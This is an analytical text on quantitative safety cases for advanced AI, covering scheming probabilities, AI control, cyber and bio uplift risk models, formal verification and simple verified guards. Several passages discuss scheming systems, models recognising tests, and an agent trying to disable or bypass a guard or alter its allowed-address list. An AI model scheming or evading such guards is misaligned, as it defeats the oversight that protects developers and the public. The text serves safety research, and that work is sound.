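In early 2025, a researcher who works on scheming put figures on a much larger doubt. He asked whether companies could make what he called high-assurance safety cases for future AI systems that outperform top human experts at almost all intellectual work. By his rough standard, a company's activities over its whole lifetime should carry less than a 0.25 per cent risk of an existential catastrophe such as human extinction.

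He thought that even if every available kind of evidence looked favourable, he might still put the probability that such a system was scheming at about 3 per cent. He estimated that to lower this to 0.25 per cent, a developer would need further evidence that is 13 times as probable if the system is safe as if it is not (a likelihood ratio of 13 to 1).

The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 3 per cent is odds of about 1 to 32, and 0.25 per cent is odds of 1 to 399. Evidence changes the odds by its likelihood ratio, so to lower the probability from 3 to 0.25 per cent the developer needs a ratio of 399/32.3, or about 12.3, which is close to his figure. Passing a test would be enough if a safe system always passed it and a scheming one passed only one time in 13.

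Ord and colleagues' formula gives nearly the same answer. If the developer is 97 per cent confident in its argument that the system is not scheming, the risk from the remaining 3 per cent stays within the limit only if a scheming system would cause a catastrophe less than about one time in twelve. Safeguards that keep a scheming system from doing damage, an approach known as AI control, could make this possible. But the researcher thought there was about a 40 per cent chance that a company could not achieve a tenfold reduction through control and stay competitive, and a 25 per cent chance that it could not achieve even a fourfold one. A tenfold reduction in the odds would leave the risk at about 0.31 per cent, still slightly over his limit.

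He also thought there was only about a 15 per cent chance of getting the favourable evidence. If a reviewer instead put the probability of scheming at 20 per cent, the developer would need a likelihood ratio of about 100 to 1. Partly for this reason, he forecast a less than 20 per cent chance that companies building such systems within four years would succeed in making high-assurance cases. Another reason was that the companies would have to protect their models from theft by the most capable governments.

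These figures are one researcher's judgement, and he expects estimates of scheming to depend heavily on what people believed before seeing the evidence. The figures also depend on his limit of 0.25 per cent, which he calls a guess. With a limit of 1 per cent, a developer starting from 3 per cent would need a ratio of only about 3 to 1. With a limit of 5 per cent, the favourable evidence would already be enough to meet the limit on scheming, though he thinks the security problem would remain. His calculation is more useful for showing how much evidence a given limit requires than for predicting whether companies will find it.

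### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Many safety engineers distrust figures like these. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Graydon and Holloway of proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety cases. The methods' proponents usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them by experiment or against historical records, and some methods gave implausible results. In later interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably turn the qualitative information in a case into single numbers. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting doubts about safety cases, adds that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. The drop from 0.43 to 0.17 shows how easily a developer could do this by leaving out some assumptions.

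Bloomfield and Rushby think their own method avoids the worst of these problems, because assessors calculate confidence only after judging the case logically sound, and the rules are conservative. Even so, they attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend using them mainly for comparison. In the cyber example, suppose that refuting the doubt about late detection would raise confidence in that leaf claim from 0.6 to 0.85. Confidence in the seven-day claim would then rise from 0.17 to 0.25. If refuting the doubt about shutdown under pressure would instead raise that leaf claim from 0.8 to 0.9, confidence in the seven-day claim would rise only to 0.20. None of these figures is reliable enough to use alone, but the larger increase is a reason to investigate the doubt about late detection first.

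Barrett and colleagues also argue that producing a number improves a case because it forces people to examine the weak steps. The review of DeepMind's case partly supports this. Two reviewers who scored the evidence numerically found it valuable to look at it from different angles, but the outputs "were not directly useful". The same team found the problem with DeepMind's theory by searching for counterexamples, which required no probabilities. The benefit may therefore come mostly from searching systematically for doubts, and developers could get much of it without publishing a confidence figure.

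People who must decide whether to release a system still cannot avoid probabilities altogether. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI risk with the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where engineers who warned against the launch also had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from expert opinion, because they must make a choice and have nothing better. Someone who refuses to estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, but acts on its claimed probability of 10⁻⁶, is in effect treating that chance as zero.

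Rough estimates can show that a claimed risk is too low and still be too imprecise to replace it. Suppose reviewers of the one-in-a-million claim put the chance of a flaw between 1 and 20 per cent, and the chance of harm given a flaw between 0.1 and 10 per cent. The resulting risk ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50. Even the lowest value is ten times the claim, so all the reviewers can agree that 10⁻⁶ is too low. But the highest value is 2,000 times the lowest, so they have no good reason to put any particular value in the safety case.

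### Independent lines of argument

A developer can reduce the effect of a possible flaw by supporting the same claim with more than one argument. If two arguments each have a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25 per cent. If the chance of harm is 1 per cent when every argument is flawed, the risk from flawed arguments falls from 5 × 10⁻⁴ with one argument to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ with two.

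Ord and colleagues found this structure in Giddings and Mangano's 2008 analysis of the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole. Giddings and Mangano first showed that several physical theories predict such a black hole would vanish almost at once. If that were wrong, they argued, a stable black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stayed trapped in the Earth without destroying it. In case this argument also failed, they calculated that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

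Assurance 2.0 allows a similar gain. Barrett and colleagues suggest that two sub-claims could support a claim better together than either does alone, if they rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone but expected if the claim is true. Suppose a reviewer is 80 per cent confident that monitoring detects novel attacks quickly, and new evidence has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if that is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false. Seeing the evidence raises the reviewer's confidence to 92 per cent. If the evidence mostly repeats what the reviewer already had, so that it has a 95 per cent chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 90 per cent chance if it is false, confidence rises only to 81 per cent.

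The arguments for a frontier model are likely to share weaknesses. Two sets of tests may use the same grading model, or may both depend on the model being tested not recognising them as tests. If the two arguments each have a 5 per cent chance of a flaw and share an assumption that fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance that both are flawed is about 1.2 per cent, nearly five times the figure for independent arguments. Adding more arguments that share the assumption cannot bring this chance below 1 per cent. If the chance of harm is 1 per cent when all the arguments are flawed, the risk is at least 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the original claim.

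## Risk estimates built from scenarios and expert judgement

Risk modelling produces a numerical risk estimate without a theory of how an AI system works. Analysts write down the events that lead from a hazard, such as a model that can write malware, to a harm, such as stolen money. They estimate the probability of each event, then multiply these probabilities together and by the size of the damage. The AI system affects the calculation only at particular steps, so analysts need to know how much it helps an attacker but not why.

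*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends using risk models as evidence inside safety cases, where an estimated rate of harm could support the main claim. It argues that safety case writers look for the smallest set of evidence that supports their claim, and that a convincing argument can hide routes to harm that nobody examined, whereas risk modellers try to list the routes.

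### From a hazard to a number

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published a general method. For a cyberattack, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine four factors:

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose that 50 criminal groups each try a certain attack four times a year, that 2 per cent of attempts succeed and that each success costs the victim $3 million. The expected loss is $12 million a year. If an AI system leads each group to make six attempts a year and raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected loss rises to $27 million. The $15 million difference is the system's uplift, the extra harm attackers can do with its help.

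Analysts using this method first choose scenarios that represent the range of attackers, targets and techniques. They break each scenario into the four factors and estimate each factor as it would be without AI. Then they pick a measurable indicator, such as a benchmark score, and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with that score. Finally, they combine the answers.

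An attack succeeds only if the attacker completes several steps. Analysts estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded, and multiply these estimates to get the probability of completing the whole attack. If the conditional probabilities are right, their product is right even when the steps are related.

Touzet and colleagues review the techniques that other industries use to map such chains. An event tree starts from one event and branches forward. For example, if a developer releases a model that writes convincing phishing emails, the tree might branch on whether criminals adapt it, whether existing defences miss the new attack, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. With invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.02 for these steps, the worst branch has a probability of 0.003. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its causes. If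 two causes are both necessary, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either is enough and they are independent, the probability is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows, with a table or formula giving the probability of each event for every state of the events that influence it. It lets analysts represent a common cause, such as a more capable model that makes several steps easier at once, and update the estimates when evidence arrives.

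Analysts rarely know any factor exactly, so they give each one a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every factor from its range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. If each of the four factors could be three times higher or lower than the best guess, the loss with all four at the top of their ranges would be 81 times the central estimate. Independent factors seldom all come out high together, so a simulation gives a range of only about one-ninth to nine times the central estimate. But if the experts are too optimistic about every factor for the same reason, the true loss could be near 81 times the central estimate. The simulation's results reflect the uncertainty people put into it, including any mistake about how the factors are related.

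### What a nuclear risk model has behind it

The nuclear industry first used these techniques on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Today, analysts estimate how often a reactor core would be damaged, then how likely the containment is to fail, and then the effects on people and the environment outside the plant. Touzet and colleagues report that analysts draw the probabilities from operating history, component tests and expert judgement, and that one analysis can include thousands of scenarios.

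Nuclear analysts, like AI modellers, use expert judgement where data is missing, but they have fewer gaps to fill. An engineer can estimate a pump's failure rate from the record of similar pumps and use established physics to calculate how hot the fuel will get if the pump stops. For AI misuse, experts have to supply most of the numbers, because there is little record of harm that investigators can trace to AI systems, no failure rate for a model's parts and no physical law that connects a benchmark score to a successful attack.

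Nuclear regulators also don't rely on the probabilities alone, because a plant must withstand the worst events in its design basis, however unlikely. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines stay watertight and can recover from flooding, goes further. It does not accept probabilistic risk assessments for certification because nobody can verify them, and instead requires checkable observations, measurements and tests. Engineers in submarine safety have still used probabilities for new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries, to decide how to change a design. They strictly separate using an estimate to improve a system from using it to prove that the system is safe, a distinction that also matters for AI.

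### Experts reading benchmark scores

SaferAI tried linking benchmark scores to risk in a small pilot. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which covered one step of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group develops and installs malware. Professional forecasters in an earlier study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25 per cent. SaferAI asked cybersecurity experts how that chance would change if the group had a language model able to solve certain tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles.

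The experts looked at five puzzles in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve. The experts had 15 minutes to read the description, give a probability, discuss it in one of two groups and give a final answer. Seven experts finished, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question.

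On average, the remaining experts thought that models available at the time would raise the chance of success to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent. But hardly any of them gave estimates near the average. For the hardest puzzle, the three experts in one group answered 70, 70 and 75 per cent, while the two in the other group both answered 38 per cent.

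The groups disagreed about what the puzzles showed. Members of the more worried group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Members of the other group thought that real malware development is a messy job with many connected problems, so solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of the ability to do it. More precise benchmark scores would not settle this, because both groups saw the same scores.

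Discussion brought the experts in each group closer together but widened the disagreement between the groups. On the fourth puzzle, answers in the more worried group ranged from 40 to 60 per cent before the discussion and from 55 to 60 afterwards. The gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 points. If Murray and colleagues had convened only one group, they would have got a narrow range of answers and probably taken it for real agreement.

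This was one of three steps given a probability in the scenario. If the groups had differed by as much on the other two, their estimates of the chance of completing the attack would have differed by a factor of nearly seven. No one could check which group was closer to the truth, because there is no count of how often criminals succeed with a model of a given ability. The 25 per cent starting point was also an estimate.

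### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI later built complete models of nine types of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) divided each attack into steps from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods and linked their estimates to scores on two benchmarks. They estimated the expected annual loss without AI, with the best AI systems of late 2025, and with a system that could reliably do every task on the benchmarks.

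A single ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached took part, so human experts estimated the uplift for only that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to answer as five different kinds of expert. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

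Estimated losses were higher with current AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and higher still with AI that could do every benchmark task. The largest increase with current AI was in amateur phishing. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across all the scenarios.

#### How far the estimates diverged

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the nine human experts' estimates on average, and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these differences multiplied, the human experts' figures implied a far larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

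The human experts also disagreed, mostly about quantities, and more so as the benchmark tasks got harder. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts' ranges were a poor guide to how uncertain they should have been. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value.

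In two scenarios, espionage by top-tier states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated expected loss was lower with current AI than without it. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Another was the way the mean was calculated. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose that the loss from an attack without AI is most likely $10 million but could range from $1 million to $100 million. The mean is $23.5 million. If a simulated expert then says that the loss with AI is most likely still $10 million, but gives a range of $8 million to $12 million, the mean falls to $10 million, even though the expert's best guess has not changed. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which lowered the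 results in this way.

#### Whether anyone could check them

SaferAI's researchers say that no objectively verifiable data connects a benchmark score to a change in a risk factor. Comparing the simulated experts' estimates with those of human experts shows whether the two agree, but the human estimates are also untested. Even the figures for attacks without AI are unreliable, because attackers hide failed attempts and victims often hide their losses.

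In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues suggest that risk models can later be checked against actual losses. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses do not rise, analysts can see that something was wrong. This makes a numerical estimate easier to check than the word "significant", which almost any outcome can fit. The nine models would be hard to test this way, however, because they leave out how defenders respond. If losses stayed flat, analysts could not tell from the total alone whether the uplift estimate was wrong or defences had improved.

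The models also work poorly for the harms that matter most to a safety case. If a kind of attack has never happened, the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Rare disasters can dominate an average, but people find it hard to include them in a best guess and a range. A one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that costs a trillion dollars adds $100 million to the expected annual loss, about eight times the $12 million in the earlier example. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage and regard them as a starting point for others to criticise.

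### Carrying a measured uplift through a chain

Researchers can measure some inputs directly, by giving an AI system to some people and not to others. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks model the laboratory work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Neither group had human guidance, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

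The main measure was completion of all three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) managed, so the trial found no significant difference. People with AI got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that the true ratio is above 1.

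This scenario is invented, apart from the trial's ratio. Each year, some groups try to carry out a biological attack. Without AI, a group has a 10 per cent chance of completing the one laboratory task it needs and, if it succeeds, a 10 per cent chance of completing everything else.

| | Without AI | Ratio of 0.74 | Ratio of 1.42 | Ratio of 2.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing the laboratory task | 10% | 7.4% | 14.2% | 26.2% |
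| Chance of completing everything else | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected attacks a year if ten groups try | 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.142 | 0.262 |
| Expected attacks a year if one group tries | 0.01 | 0.0074 | 0.0142 | 0.0262 |

With ten groups, the central estimate is about 1.4 attacks a decade, compared with one a decade without AI. The interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.6 attacks, so the result is compatible with a modest reduction in risk, no change, or a rate more than two and a half times as high. Neither a developer nor a critic could use it to show whether AI adds risk.

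A longer chain makes the interval wider. If the attack required three laboratory tasks and the same unknown ratio applied to all of them, the combined ratio would be between 0.4 and 18. If the ratio varied independently between tasks, the range would be roughly 0.9 to 8. Both ranges still include 1. The trial also gives a reason to be careful with this multiplication, because cubing 1.42 gives 2.9, but the pooled model's estimate for completing the three core tasks was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

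The trial is also a rare test of expert forecasts. Before seeing the results, subject experts and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The internet group had five successes, fewer than forecast, but a true rate of 12 per cent would still produce five or fewer about one time in ten. The forecasters badly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, since their forecast implied about 21 successes and there were four. But they also expected AI to multiply the chance of success by 2.25, and the trial was too small to rule that out.

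Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real group would also have to do. Developers have since released much more capable models, and an interval measured on mid-2025 models does not bound the uplift from these newer ones.

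### Uses that such numbers can bear

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of one attack in 20 years, or 0.05 a year, for the invented scenario. Across the trial's whole interval, the expected rate is above the limit if ten groups try each year and below it if one does. Whether the limit is met therefore depends on the number of groups, which nobody has measured, and not on the randomised trial. A developer could meet the limit by choosing one defensible guess over another. Any route to harm that the analysts left out would add to the rate, just as a flaw in an argument does.

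The same calculation does help show what to study next. In the scenario, going from one group to ten changes the estimate by a factor of 10, while going from the bottom to the top of the trial's interval changes it by a factor of 3.5. Intelligence about how many groups are trying would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than a second trial would. A real model may not give such a clear answer. SaferAI's researchers found that their four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

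Comparisons between versions of an AI system can be more reliable than absolute figures, because some of the unknowns cancel out. If a new version doubles the chance of completing the laboratory task, it doubles the expected number of attacks whether one group is trying or ten. This holds only if the new version does not also lead more groups to try, and in SaferAI's models, AI can change the number of attackers. The comparison also requires a precise measurement of uplift. A trial would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in the completion rate from 5 to 10 per cent.

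Ranking scenarios to decide which defences to build first needs even less precision. A company can reasonably work first on an attack whose estimated loss is a hundred times larger than another's, even if both estimates are off by a factor of five. But the errors have to be similar across scenarios, or small compared with the gaps between the estimates. In SaferAI's results, the simulated experts' narrow ranges pushed some estimates down more than others, which could change the ranking.

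Advocates of risk modelling still prefer uncertain numbers to none. Many developers currently set thresholds for a model's capabilities and add safeguards when the model reaches one. Murray and colleagues object that nobody can tell from this how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether it is enough. Experts who have to give numbers also reveal where they disagree. In the pilot, a gap of more than 30 points was traced to a single question about hacking puzzles. Touzet and colleagues add that numbers let decision-makers compare AI with better-understood risks, though they warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. These are good reasons to build the models and publish the assumptions, but weaker reasons to put the final figure in a safety case, where a reader may mistake a guess about the number of attackers for a measurement.

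Many of these difficulties extend beyond SaferAI's work. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, reviewed every stage of the process, from planning to mitigation, and sorted the unresolved problems into three types. Some reflect a lack of scientific consensus, which fits the split between the two groups of experts over what a benchmark score means. Others arise because AI practice conflicts with or strains established risk management. For instance, under the standards an organisation should begin by stating a system's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The third type is failure to apply agreed methods, which arguably includes having one expert review a whole set of estimates when accepted practice is to use a panel. Ziosi and colleagues do not propose solutions, and they caution that an area with few listed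 problems may be one that researchers have not yet explored enough to describe its problems clearly.

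## Proofs and direct inspection of models as evidence

Tests, confidence calculations and risk models all produce numbers, but not an explanation of why a model should behave safely in untested cases. Some researchers are trying to supply that explanation by proving that a system stays within set limits, placing a small verified program next to the model, inspecting the model's internal workings, or arguing from how developers trained it. Each approach would support a different kind of number if it worked.

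### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, meets a written specification. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI systems around such proofs, an approach they call Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

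Developers need the world model because most safety requirements concern outcomes. A verifier needs only the program to check that it never prints a certain word. To check that a household robot never injures anyone, the verifier also needs a description of how people and objects move.

Translating software from one programming language to another is one of the easier applications. A language model writes the new program. The specification requires this program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model describes the inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. The verifier checks only the new program, so nobody has to understand the language model that wrote it.

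Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten formal rules for a few properties | 7: a complete description of everything people might want in any situation |
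| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated red-teaming | 10: a sound limit on the failure probability, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Most tests that developers rely on today fall between levels 1 and 4 on the verifier scale. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much of the range of possible cases it has yet to cover. At level 9, it establishes an upper bound on the true probability of failure.

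A successful guarantee might read: "In this world model, the system violates this specification with a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ a year." This is an upper limit on a failure rate, which is what a quantitative safety case needs, and it would cover untested cases. But it holds only as far as the world model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least:

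(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees a 99.9 per cent chance that the system stays safe for 1,000 steps, but only a 37 per cent chance for a million steps. To keep the chance of an unsafe outcome below 10⁻⁷ over a million steps, ε would have to be about 10⁻¹³. The proof cannot establish the value of ε, which measures how well the mathematics matches the world. Someone has to estimate it from evidence, and that estimate faces the earlier difficulty of judging whether an argument is sound.

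### Objections to Guaranteed Safe AI

#### The world model may be wrong

Critics argue that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Both replies are reasonable, but a guarantee that fully reflects the uncertainty about a general-purpose assistant's surroundings might be too weak to support any decision.

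Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but such a model could exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can audit. They acknowledge this problem for human behaviour, where they doubt that anyone can build a model that is both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest that the verifier instead check the system against a set of things people might do. This avoids having to predict what any person will do, but a large enough set will include behaviour that makes almost any action unsafe, so the verifier would reject useful systems too.

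Shorter deployments help somewhat. A developer can verify the AI for a limited period, monitor it for signs that the world model is wrong, and switch to a trusted backup if any appear. The risk still accumulates over successive periods unless monitoring catches the errors in time.

#### Harm resists specification

Narrow systems can have clear specifications. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) gives the example of automatic emergency braking. Engineers define a set of known safe states for the car and its surroundings, then try to prove that braking from any state in the set leads to another in the set. Even here, the proof relies on uncertain sensors to determine which state the car is in.

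A specification that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a detailed account of the world, because the same advice can help one person and hurt another. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it. Developers could try to learn the specification from human choices, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that most such data fits many sets of preferences, no matter how much data there is.

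Proponents of safety proofs reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI could help people write and criticise specifications. They also recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system. An engineer who cannot define correct recognition of a pedestrian can still require that the car not hit anyone. This works where the harmful event is physical and easy to recognise, but harmful persuasion and bad advice are themselves hard to define.

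#### Proofs may not scale

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that in 2024, proving even fairly simple properties of ordinary software took a great deal of specialist work. They mainly propose training AI systems to write the proofs. People would not have to trust these systems, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one and a checker can be a few hundred lines of code. Developers could also replace parts of a neural network with conventional programs that are easier to verify. If proofs took less work, much of the objection that they are impractical would disappear, but the problems with the world model and the specification would remain.

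A proof can be correct and still not rule out every attack. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want verification to extend down to the chips.

#### What exists

Engineers have built world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and researchers have solved simple cases of verified code translation. General-purpose models have nothing comparable. Barrett and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that they knew of no safety case arguing that a model's aims make it harmless wherever people deploy it. A proof covering a frontier model's behaviour in every setting would have supported such a case. Dalrymple and colleagues expect useful partial results sooner, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers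 that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

### A verified guard beside an unverified model

These partial results cover small components with clear specifications. A developer who cannot verify a model may still be able to verify a simple program that blocks one of the model's dangerous actions. Engineers had a similar combination in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system contained about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it had no faults. The backup system was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system could shut down the reactor on its own.

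*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) works out what failure rate engineers can claim for a complex system A paired with a simple system B. The probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act, is p_A. The probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains some fault that could ever make it fail, is p_B. Testers can estimate p_A by running A many times, but estimating p_B requires judgement about the analysis, proofs and tests of B.

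The pair fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore:

P(pair fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= p_A × p_B

The inequality is cautious because it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does. The last line is the important step, and it holds because whether B is imperfect doesn't change from one demand to the next. Someone who already knows p_A therefore learns nothing about whether A will fail this time from hearing that B has a fault somewhere.

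Engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two ordinary systems in this way, because demands that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply one system's failure rate by the probability that the other contains a fault, a probability that does not vary from one demand to the next.

#### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent must never send data outside a company's network. Tests show that it tries to in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks. A small program checks every connection against a list of allowed addresses, and engineers put the chance of a flaw in this program at 1 in 100. The probability of a leak on any task is then at most 1 in 100,000. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 300,000 tasks without a leak, whereas supporting the 1 in 1,000 figure for the agent takes about 3,000 tasks without an attempt.

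The 1 in 100,000 figure is an average over two possibilities rather than a steady failure rate. Over a million tasks, there is a 99 per cent chance that the program has no flaw and leaks no data, and a 1 per cent chance that it has a flaw and up to about 1,000 leaks occur. The expected number of leaks is therefore ten at most, but a regulator who would accept ten leaks might not accept a 1 per cent chance of 1,000.

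Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and a single misunderstanding could make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a third figure, C, the assessors' probability that a shared problem defeats both systems:

P(pair fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are the assessors' average estimates of p_A and p_B, excluding the shared problem. With 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If both systems improved until P_A and P_B were each 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby chose 10⁻⁵ for C partly because British nuclear guidance recommended that limit for claims about shared causes.

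Engineers can also state their confidence in each figure separately and apply the sum of doubts rule. If they are 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85 per cent confident that the pair's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸.

#### When the result holds

A safety monitor must guard against the right event. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The control computer in charge was generating the right pump commands but could not send them. Another component monitored the fuel independently, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the emergency to a mistaken idea of when a control computer was healthy,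 which the designers had built into several parts of the system.

B must also be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be credible. They consider values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for well-verified software. A neural network that screens a model's answers does not qualify, because its developers know that it misses some harmful ones. If a test reveals even one failure in B, engineers have to replace it and assess the replacement from scratch. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the reasoning to a "quasi-perfect" B, which may fail, but so rarely that it is practically equivalent to a perfect one. A typical screening model would still fall far short of this slightly weaker condition.

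The estimate of p_A must describe the demands that actually occur. If an attacker finds a prompt that always works, p_A rises to 1 and the bound rises to p_B. In the example, the developer could then claim only a 99 per cent chance that no data leaks.

Unlike an ordinary faulty component, an AI agent might also try to disable or bypass the guard. The verification of B would have to cover those attempts. Its developer would also have to show that the agent cannot change the list of allowed addresses.

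A guard can also cause trouble by acting when it should not. Littlewood and Rushby include the harm from such false alarms in the total risk. A guard that blocks legitimate connections may only annoy people, but one that halts an agent halfway through repairing a power grid could cause damage.

The method can therefore support a quantitative claim about events that a short program can recognise, such as a forbidden network connection or an oversized payment. It cannot do so for harmful advice, because no short program can recognise it. This still improves on a claim about the model alone, since a developer can choose to deploy a model only where a short program can recognise the worst events.

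### Reading a model's internals

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. If it succeeded completely, a developer could extract the rules a model follows and prove facts about them directly. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this as an alternative to Guaranteed Safe AI, since it needs no separate world model. They suspect it may be harder, because the rules for behaving well in a domain can be far more complicated than the domain itself. For example, a set of rules for playing chess well would be much longer than the rules of chess, which fit on a page.

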